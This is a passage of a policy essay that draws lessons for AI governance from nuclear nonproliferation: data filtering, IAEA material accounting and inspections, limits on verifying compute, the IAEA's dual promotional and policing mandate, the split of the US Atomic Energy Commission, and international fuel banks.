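Converting research reactors to low-enriched uranium (LEU) succeeded because the safer fuel did the same job. AI developers can do something similar when most customers would not miss a dangerous ability and the training data behind it can be identified and left out.

Some biological knowledge fits this description. A bank, a school or a software company loses nothing if its model knows little about how viruses become more transmissible. In the protein experiments, leaving out viruses did almost no harm to predictions about other proteins. Vaccine researchers do need this knowledge, just as a few research reactors still need HEU, and a supplier could give them a complete model under stricter conditions. Detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons is even easier to leave out, since very few legitimate customers need it.

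Removing a model's ability to find software flaws is not a suitable safeguard, because programming assistants need that ability for ordinary work and defenders rely on it as much as attackers do. Removing it would also leave flaws for someone else to find. The *Singapore Consensus* says that new models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

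Roland's experiment shows that a developer can separate what security researchers write, but it did not test whether the skill of finding flaws can be separated too. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers about security, while ordinary computer code stayed in the main model, and the experiment measured how well the model predicted text. Developers may have more success with later steps, such as turning a flaw into a working attack, where Anthropic's models have already differed from one another.

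O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse, that a model can pick up almost anywhere. Finding software flaws is a skill rather than a tendency, but it also seems to draw on a lot of ordinary material. Researchers could check by training a strong programming model without any writing on security and measuring how many flaws it finds. If it found nearly as many as a model trained with that writing, filtering would be the wrong tool for cybersecurity, and suppliers would have to rely on controlling who uses the model and on repairing software quickly.

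## Whether inspectors can tell peaceful use from forbidden use

A technology's design can slow down an owner who wants to misuse it, but rarely stops them, so governments also check what owners do. Because nuclear inspectors cannot observe a government's intentions, they measure its plutonium to work out whether any is missing.

### How nuclear accounting works

Under IAEA safeguards, a government declares its facilities, their design and the nuclear material in them, and inspectors check those declarations. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, trace some of the methods to a commercial reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, which the IAEA first inspected in 1969. Power companies were already sending agents there to watch the measurements, because their contracts guaranteed how much material the plant would recover. The IAEA later adopted much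 of what these agents did.

The central method resembles a financial audit. At the end of a set period, the operator measures all the material in the plant and compares the result with the records:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors check the operator's figures against their own measurements and samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a tank or container, and cameras record activity in places such as the pools that hold used fuel. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

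Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect a sudden diversion within a month for separated plutonium or HEU, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

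The deadlines roughly follow the time a prepared country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. For separated plutonium, the agency estimates one to three weeks, or seven to ten days if the plutonium is already metal. Inspectors could therefore meet their one-month detection goal and still be too late to stop the country from making the parts.

### When the error is larger than a bomb

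At a power station, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel, so inspectors there have to measure liquids and powders, which they can't do exactly.

Johnson (2009) uses Japan's Rokkasho plant as an example in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, so an uncertainty of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The plant has not started commercial operation, and its owner expects the first plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

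If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, the typical size of a chance error, inspectors who wanted to keep false alarms down to 5 percent could raise the alarm only when more than about 130 kilograms seemed to be missing. A country that took 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a country that took nothing. Using similar figures, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) calculate in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that a loss would have to reach 246 kilograms for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

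Working plants have had errors of this size. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, apparently because powder had stuck to its equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment to get the figure below 10 kilograms. At Sellafield in England, a pipe leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, and the escaped liquid contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium.

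The Sellafield plutonium was still inside the plant, and Kuperman and colleagues do not accuse Japan of planning a diversion. An operator who wanted to steal plutonium would also have to get past seals, cameras and surprise inspections. But these measures cannot cover every pipe and valve in a reprocessing plant, and the agency has lowered its accounting goal to match what its instruments can detect. These limits are another reason to share reactor fuel more readily than reprocessing plants.

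Owners also have secrets to protect. In 2004 Brazil hid much of the equipment at its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and covers before inspectors arrived, saying it had to protect commercial information. The two sides reached an agreement later that year.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Accurate accounts are of little use if a country leaves things out of them. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the areas they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne was one of the chief inspectors the IAEA sent to Iraq in 1991, when the UN Security Council ordered a search of the whole country after the Gulf War.

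Iraq said Tarmiya was a transformer factory, but the first inspection team noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. The discs were magnets for an old method of enriching uranium. When the next team arrived unannounced at a military camp, nearly a hundred trucks carrying the equipment tried to leave by the back gate, and the inspectors photographed them.

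In July 1991 Iraq admitted to several enrichment projects and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. It had also produced and separated a little plutonium in safeguarded facilities, according to an IAEA record from that year. Almost none of this appeared in the accounts that inspectors had been checking. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the weapons program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

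The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it tells the agency more about its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places, so they can judge whether its declaration is complete as well as correct. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. For 2025 the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries remained in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating 63 others, according to an EU statement.

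The protocol is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can refuse it or stop applying it, as Iran did long before its present dispute with inspectors. Kuperman and colleagues add that the agency relaxes some checks at declared plants once it concludes that a country has no hidden ones. They think this relies too much on the agency's ability to find every hidden plant.

### Why countries accept inspection of some technologies

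The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) theorize that whether agreements to limit a dual-use technology are possible depends on two features. One is distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, which Hickey also considers. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical form, how countries develop and deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

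If peaceful and forbidden uses look alike, other countries need closer inspection to detect cheating. If a technology is widespread, inspectors will also see things they didn't come to check, including military weaknesses and trade secrets. Agreements are therefore hardest to reach when both problems occur.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that countries have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, which brought the total to 29 cases.

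| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. Governments agreed on limits with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and combat aircraft. Many agreements, with restricted inspection or none. |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, several with intrusive inspection. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements. |

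They found peaceful and forbidden uses of nuclear technology hard to tell apart by every measure. But the technology has few uses and is mostly kept separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, though only about nuclear technology, and they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

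Cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from peaceful technology and are widely used, and efforts to limit them failed. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement covering a technology with both traits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the convention has no formal inspections and that the Soviet Union's secret program was exposed by defectors rather than detected through the convention.

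The best evidence for the theory comes from rockets and satellites, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over both. In 1964 they failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos and looked different from space launchers, and the United States could accept limits without inspections. Over the same period, peaceful satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. In 1979 the two countries signed a missile treaty while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress.

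The rest of the evidence is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe sorted the cases themselves, and only three of the six in the nuclear category clearly support their prediction. They also say politics and the balance of power affect the outcome.

### Where AI would fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same category as cyber weapons. Any sign of its purpose would be in its software, which countries would refuse to show a rival because it would reveal so much about their other weapons and products. They conclude that negotiators will not be able to overcome the obstacles to controlling military AI. They suggest rules on how countries use AI instead of what AI they may own, although other countries could then respond only after the damage is done.

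This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but the study did not test it. The study excluded technologies that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves, such as electricity and microprocessors, and it describes AI as one of these. The exclusion made sense because countries had little to gain from limiting such technologies, and counting them would have made the evidence for the theory look stronger than it was. Countries may have more to gain from limiting frontier AI.

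Most plans to monitor AI also avoid the hardest part, working out what a model is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to check for danger directly. Inspectors can try to measure computation by counting chips and recording how long the chips run.

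### What records of computation could show

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for new training runs. A thousand chips would reach that limit in about 29 days if each sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year, so an error of 1 percent in its records could hide about a dozen forbidden runs. That number is close to the ten bombs' worth of plutonium at Rokkasho.

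Errors in accounting for computation would have different causes from errors in accounting for plutonium. Some plutonium stays behind in a plant's pipes, and chemists can measure plutonium in waste far less accurately than a computer can count its own operations. Inspectors of AI would worry more about false records, undeclared chips, and training runs disguised as ordinary customer work.

A hidden site is easier to find if it is large. A hundred thousand chips need roughly 100 megawatts or more, and a power supply of that size could reveal a site, as it helped to do at Tarmiya. A thousand chips need only a megawatt or two, which an ordinary factory might use. A high limit on training is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one, but it also permits more capable models.

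Even perfect training records would not show who would use the model, how much algorithmic advances had improved it, or where any copies of its weights were. Some models also become more capable without a new training run when they use more computation on each answer.

Timing could be a bigger problem with AI than with plutonium. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks it plausible that some dangerous steps in AI could take hours or less, though others may take months. Monthly inspections would miss the fast ones, so monitors would need records during training.

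### Which of the IAEA's tools would carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI, given the technology, institutions, politics and time involved, and discusses three in detail. Most people who argue about an "IAEA for AI" treat the agency as a whole.

Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, because AI companies already publish reports on their models but could stop. An itemised list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, since no international body has the power to demand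 one.

The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce each tool, and the tools that are easiest to introduce give the least assurance. The press had speculated about Iraq's nuclear program for years before 1991, but inspectors had no hard information. Lists of AI hardware are the nearest equivalent to nuclear accounting, and the obstacle to creating them is mostly political.

Krawec thinks the IAEA works because it compares information from different sources. The voluntary reports it receives now include trade in uranium concentrate. Such records might have exposed some of Iraq's undeclared imports. Chip makers' sales records could serve a similar purpose if monitors compared them with what data centres declared.

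### Better monitoring as better spying

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, agrees that large training runs are fairly visible but doubts that this settles the question. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A joint body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and could ask to visit a site if the two did not match.

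The same records would be useful to spies. A series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and information about hiring and shipments, the records might reveal when a new model was due. Each side would also have to worry that its rival could store the records and extract more from them with future AI systems.

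Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis helps detect cheating, but it can also make agreement harder because each piece of data reveals more.

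Something similar happened with nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

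Optimists reply that monitors can learn what they need without seeing everything. Data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, and an agreement could require operators to record how they used them. Controls built into chips could sign those records, and cryptographic methods could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing the data or the training method.

Arms control offers a precedent for inspecting only part of a site. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, describes how American inspectors checked the trucks leaving a Soviet factory under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Missiles had to leave by the gate, so inspectors could check for them there, but the same check would miss model weights sent over a network.

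Daley accepts much of the optimists' case. Researchers have reduced the information that leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a complete system would withstand a hostile government. The optimists' case is stronger for an agreement to give warning of very large training runs than for one to separate peaceful models from military ones. Even a warning agreement needs both sides to want it, and a country that expects a short lead to become permanent has little reason to announce its plans.

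Governments could test these methods before agreeing on any limits. Daley wants AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists to measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. An international group of scientists did similar work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but that work took two decades.

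## One agency that both promotes and polices

Inspectors can't use better instruments in a country that refuses to admit them. The founders of the IAEA had the agency help countries with nuclear technology as well as inspect them, so that countries would have a reason to join. The United States also had one agency both promote and regulate its own reactors, until it separated the two duties in 1974. People designing institutions for AI can therefore find nuclear precedents for both combining and separating these duties.

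### How the Statute ties help to inspection

The IAEA has two duties, to promote atomic energy and to keep its help from being used for weapons. Article III of its Statute lists the tasks that follow from these duties, and most of them are promotional. The agency may encourage research, train scientists, supply materials and equipment, and build its own facilities, with special regard for poorer countries. It also sets safety standards and runs safeguards.

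Articles XI and XII connect the two duties. A country that wants help with a project applies to the agency's Board of Governors, which considers whether the project is sound and safe, and whether the country could manage without help. If the Board approves, the country promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards. The agency can then examine the plant's design, require records and send inspectors. If they find a breach, the Board tells the country to correct it and informs the UN Security Council. If the country does not comply, the Board can cut off the help and ask for the equipment back.

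Under this design, countries accepted inspection in exchange for assistance. The NPT weakened this connection by requiring its non-nuclear-weapon members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, even if the agency has never helped them. A threat to withdraw aid also has little effect on a country that got its important plants elsewhere. In 2007 the Board cut back the agency's aid to Iran after the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran went on enriching uranium. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that the agency has no authority to act directly and only gives information to the Security Council and its members. The Statute allows a few penalties, including suspending a member's privileges, but none would stop a determined government.

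The Board has 35 members, each with one vote. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 under regional quotas. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds, so 12 votes can block it if all members vote. Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia have 11 elected seats between them. Countries that want technical help therefore have a good deal of influence over what the agency spends on inspections.

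### Where the money goes

Members' dues pay for the agency's regular budget. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) divides the operating part for 2026 as follows.

| Program | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification, mainly safeguards | 171.4 | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
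| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |

Technical cooperation is the agency's name for its aid to members, in fields such as cancer treatment, agriculture and water management. The 7 percent pays only for managing this aid, and the projects themselves have separate funding, which the agency expected to reach €129.1 million in 2026. Adding the management costs and the programs for nuclear power and nuclear techniques brings the total for mainly promotional work to about €256 million, about 50 percent more than verification receives from dues. The comparison is rough, because some of the aid improves safety and governments also make voluntary payments for verification.

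Governments must pay dues to the agency, but most of the money for technical cooperation comes from voluntary contributions. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that negotiates jointly with China, complained in May that this funding was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". It wants a budget that treats promotion, safety and safeguards as equally important, and it asked the agency to put savings from staff costs into technical cooperation. The EU also supports technical cooperation, but stressed that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material under inspection grows.

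Neither side is likely to get much more money. Members agreed to keep the regular budget for 2026 at its 2025 level without allowing for inflation, and the draft for 2027 does the same. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, report that the United States and China, whose dues together make up 45 percent of the annual budget, have increasingly paid late. In June Grossi warned that the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years of dues, so a large contributor can leave the agency badly short of money before it faces any penalty.

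Carlson and Tilemann call the delays bullying and worry that voluntary payments give donors too much say in the agency's priorities. The Group of 77 puts such payments at 34.7 percent of the agency's revenue in 2025. This problem would be harder for an AI agency, because its two richest members would probably also be the countries it most needed to inspect.

### What the promotional half achieved

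Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, argues that the double mandate was pivotal to the agency's legitimacy, acceptance and success, according to the Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*. The two duties look contradictory, but an agency that only inspected might have attracted few members in the 1950s. Negotiators could not explain how safeguards would work in practice, and developing countries suspected the great powers of using them to limit access to the technology. India, with Soviet support, opposed the safeguards.

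The agency therefore began mostly as a scientific and technical organisation. It hired its first inspector two years after it was founded and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *Inspectors for Peace*. It began inspecting on a large scale only after the NPT came into force in 1970. By then it had members, laboratories and a staff of nuclear specialists, and governments were used to dealing with it.

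The mandate probably also helped with recruitment. The 1946 consultants doubted that good scientists would take a policing job, but an agency that also does research and helps hospitals is a more attractive employer. Its inspectors can also consult colleagues who know how the plants work.

Other historians are less sure how deliberate this was. In H-Diplo's *RJISSF Roundtable 15-24* (2024), Kurosaki, a specialist on Japan's nuclear policy, asks how seriously the agency's leaders worried about its survival. That is a fair question, but the mandate could have helped the agency whether or not anyone planned it. More importantly, the aid was only one reason to accept inspection. Suppliers demanded safeguards on what they sold, and the NPT separately promised access to peaceful technology, so nobody can say how many countries would have let inspectors in without the agency's aid.

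The slow start also meant that nuclear technology was already spreading while the IAEA was still winning members. India's CIRUS reactor, which made the plutonium for the 1974 test, started up two years before the agency's first inspection.

### What it cost

The IAEA has a duty to enlarge the use of nuclear energy, which gives it an interest in the industry's growth. In the foreword to the 2026–27 budget, its director general welcomes rising interest in atomic energy and lists projects that promote it, including Atoms4NetZero and one on small reactors. He also reports that the agency already safeguards a record amount of nuclear material, and that the amount will rise rapidly if governments keep their promises to triple nuclear capacity. The agency is therefore encouraging growth that will add to its inspectors' work while its members hold the budget flat.

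Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals within the agency sometimes slow its adoption of new inspection tools. He also finds little evidence that safeguards have stopped a diversion in time. In the four most prominent recent cases he considers, countries broke the rules and the agency caught only North Korea, even though it appeared to meet its formal targets for timely detection.

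But the missed cases are weak evidence against the double mandate. An agency that only did inspections, with the same legal powers, would also have missed Iraq's secret plants. The aid itself is a more direct problem, because Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving the agency's help with the fuel cycle were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to be careful about which kinds of help an agency gives, but help with radiotherapy does not carry the same risk.

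### Whether the double mandate suits AI

Harry Law and Lewis Ho asked in 2023 whether a dual mandate could be a model for the global governance of AI. Hatz reports that they think it inappropriate to copy any single institution directly, and that they consider software much harder to monitor than nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes the second point further, arguing that an "IAEA for AI" with nothing physical to measure would copy the agency's form but lack its source of knowledge.

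Both objections concern policing. Promotion would be much easier to copy, because governments already know how to pay for training and computing. An AI agency could therefore repeat the IAEA's first decade, with a popular aid program and almost no inspections. AI companies release new models so quickly that the agency might not have a decade to establish inspections.

The agency's interest in growth would depend on what it promoted. Belfield wants his International AI Agency to help countries build skills and computing infrastructure and to support AI projects for the public good. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) similarly recommends education and training to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. An agency could do all of this with models that had already passed its tests, and would then have no stake in whether anyone trained a more powerful one.

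But Belfield also says his agency would promote frontier AI development and make sure it was safe. Promoting development is closer to the IAEA's support for nuclear power, and it is harder to justify. In 1957 nuclear power was a new industry with hardly any customers, while AI companies have raised enormous sums and found customers without an international agency's help. A narrower mandate to spread the use of tested models in countries that would otherwise go without them would still give those countries a reason to join.

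### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose first priority was weapons. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the commission had to both encourage them to build reactors and decide whether the reactors were safe. By the early 1970s many people thought it favoured the industry. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own experts doubted that the systems would work as the commission assumed.

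Opponents of nuclear power wanted a tougher regulator. Many supporters also favoured splitting the AEC, hoping a separate regulator would win back public trust and issue licences faster. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection of civilian reactors in January 1975. Research, promotion and weapons production went to another new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

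The Reactor Safety Study shows what a joint agency can do well and why outsiders might not trust it. The AEC commissioned the study partly to restore confidence in nuclear power. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) credits it with introducing a new method. Analysts estimated how likely a reactor core was to melt, how likely radiation was then to escape, and how many people would become ill or die, rather than considering only the accidents that designers expected. This was a large advance that required the kind of expertise the AEC had.

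The study also relied on uncertain data about equipment and overlooked some causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing parts. These flaws do not prove that the AEC wanted a reassuring answer, since any first attempt would have had some. The NRC published the final version in its first year, then distanced itself from the study in 1979. It had no duty to promote reactors, so it had less to lose than the AEC by admitting the flaws.

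### The orders of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders on nuclear power, including one on reforming the NRC. It told the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to consider not only safety but also the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security. It also told the commission to reconsider two foundations of its radiation rules, the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk in proportion to its size and the principle that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable.

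The administration's reason was that the NRC had become too cautious. According to the order, only two of the reactors the commission had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and the commission had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without considering the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. Trump wanted to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, and the order listed AI among the industries that would need the electricity.

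In their report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticised the changes. They say the government is using a supposed AI arms race as an excuse to reduce the regulator's independence and question long-established safety standards without well-researched replacements. They also see a possible conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms meant to supply their data centres. They doubt the changes will deliver power in time, because a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop and AI companies want the electricity within a few.

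The government has a point about incentives, because people blame a regulator much more readily for an accident than for a power station that nobody built. A regulator that considers only safety may therefore be too slow. Deadlines are a reasonable response, provided the commission can still refuse an application. Telling the commission to weigh the benefits of more nuclear power is riskier, because it brings back part of the AEC's dual role inside the agency that Congress created to end it. A separate agency is also independent only to the extent that the people who can appoint and dismiss its leaders allow. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before the end of his term.

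### Who promotes and tests AI

The US Commerce Department both promotes and polices AI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, mostly through voluntary agreements with companies. The department renamed the centre in June 2025, dropping "Safety" from the title, and told it to help resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A month later Trump ordered the department to set up a program to promote exports of American AI, from chips to finished applications. A bad test result could therefore embarrass a company whose products the department is helping to sell.

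Britain has a similar arrangement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and researches their risks. The department was also responsible for the government's 2025 plan to attract data centres and get more people using AI. The institute was set up to do research rather than regulate, and it has relied on companies for access to their models.

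Neither body started out with the AEC's power to license, so the main danger was that officials would choose easier tests, or keep quiet about bad results, to avoid upsetting companies their department wanted to attract. Closeness to industry also had an advantage, because a company has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to testers who can't fine it or stop the release. Developing countries similarly found it easier to join an agency that also offered them help.

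Whether one agency should both promote and police a technology depends mainly on whether it can compel inspections. The IAEA cannot enter a country that has not agreed to inspections, so it needs to offer something in return, and an international AI agency would too. Its members could limit the conflict between promotion and policing by funding inspections from compulsory dues and by having the agency promote the use of tested models instead of the development of new ones. A national regulator needs no such incentive, because the law already requires companies to obey it. Combining the two duties in a national regulator therefore brings most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits. Several studies of domestic regulation in Hatz's review also call for a single outside body with a clear mandate.

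By this test, a voluntary testing institute can reasonably stay in a department that promotes AI, as long as it is free to publish its findings. Once a government can use those findings to block a model, the decision to block should be made outside that department. The Commerce Department has already reached that point, since it also runs the export controls that kept foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models for part of June 2026.

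## Fuel banks and access to AI without the weights

A country that can always buy reactor fuel has no civilian need for its own enrichment plant. Since the 1970s, governments have tried to make foreign fuel supplies dependable enough that most countries would leave enrichment to a few suppliers. Hosted access to AI follows a similar idea, because customers can use a frontier model while the owner keeps the weights.

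### Two ways to share a plant

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in the early 1970s because none could enrich uranium at a competitive price for its own reactors alone. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), written by an independent group of experts, says the three governments also expected joint management to keep the technology from spreading. A committee of the three governments oversees who may buy from Urenco and who may receive its technology, while commercial managers run the business. Despite this oversight, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan.

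Eurodif, the other European venture, kept the technology in one country. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran invested in a single plant in France, and each was entitled to enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. Only France knew how the plant's most sensitive parts worked, so the other four did not learn how to build an enrichment plant.

Eurodif's members had to take and pay for their share whether or not they needed it. Italy had signed up for 23 percent of the output but could not use it all because its nuclear program grew more slowly than planned. Iran gave up most of its reactor plans after the 1979 revolution and wanted its money back. It eventually recovered most of its investment but never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. Their account leaves out Iran's own decision to cancel, but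 they were likely to see it that way after Iran had paid for fuel and received none.

### From shared ownership to a guaranteed supply

Between 1975 and 1987 a series of international studies considered regional fuel plants, shared plutonium stores and guarantees of supply, and found most of the ideas technically feasible. The IAEA experts say the efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a country should have to promise to take part.

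Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived the idea in September 2003. He suggested that civilian programs use plutonium and highly enriched uranium only under multilateral control, and that countries be assured of fuel services. The experts he appointed the next year recommended starting with long-term commercial contracts backed by governments, then adding guarantees involving the IAEA. After that, countries would voluntarily convert national plants to shared ownership and build new jointly owned ones. If nuclear power expanded greatly, they would set up stronger arrangements for whole regions.

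The experts found that the fuel market already worked well for most customers. In two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A guarantee would therefore matter mainly to a country whose suppliers cut it off for political reasons. The experts thought that country would probably have to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return, and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. They did not expect governments to make shared plants compulsory soon, because that would change the bargain in Article IV of the NPT.

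Horner and Meier recount in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* that President George W. Bush's February 2004 proposal would have required countries to "renounce" enrichment and reprocessing, and would have banned sales of the equipment to any country without a working plant. Many potential customers complained, and American officials eventually dropped that language. The IAEA's later fuel bank does not require customers to renounce anything. This made it acceptable to more governments, but it also removed the restraint that the guarantee was originally meant to secure.

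### Reserves in Russia, America and Kazakhstan

Russia and the IAEA agreed in 2010 on a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) at Angarsk in Siberia (International Peace Institute, 2010). The reserve holds about 120 tonnes. Angarsk also has an international enrichment centre in which other countries can buy shares without receiving the technology, much as they did in Eurodif.

The United States made its own reserve by diluting HEU left over from its weapons program. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) lists it as the "Reliable Fuel Supply" program. Britain promised not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. Each of the three offers depends on a national government, so it is of limited use to a country that expects that government to cut off its supply.

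The IAEA's bank was meant to avoid this problem. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered $50 million if governments added $100 million. The investor Warren Buffett funded the offer, which NTI credits with inspiring the other donors. By June 2009 the United States had pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan offered to host the bank and later contributed money. The IAEA's Board approved the bank in 2010, but the first uranium did not arrive until October 2019.

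The bank holds 90 tonnes of LEU at a metallurgical plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen (Ust-Kamenogorsk). Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that this is enough to fill the core of one large reactor or refuel it three times. The world had about 440 power reactors in 2021. The $150 million in pledges was meant to cover setting up the bank and running it until 2036.

A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get LEU any other way. The IAEA also requires it to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, with no safeguards problem under consideration by the Board. As far as is publicly known, no country had drawn on the bank by late 2026. The bank is a form of insurance, so going unused doesn't make it a failure, but there is no direct evidence that it has persuaded any country to give up enrichment.

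Even this supply depends partly on the great powers. A French company provided the first shipment, which travelled by ship to Russia and then by train to Kazakhstan. The second was Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant. The IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China, so a customer on bad terms with both could have trouble getting its fuel out.

### Why many developing countries objected

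The fuel bank nearly stalled in 2009, when many of the countries it was meant to help opposed it. Horner and Meier observe that every proposal until then had come from current or potential suppliers. ElBaradei told the Board that no country would lose any rights by accepting fuel, but several governments suspected that the bank was a first step towards limiting enrichment. Brazil's ambassador, Antonio Guerreiro, said that the exercise of an inalienable right "cannot be looked at with suspicion".

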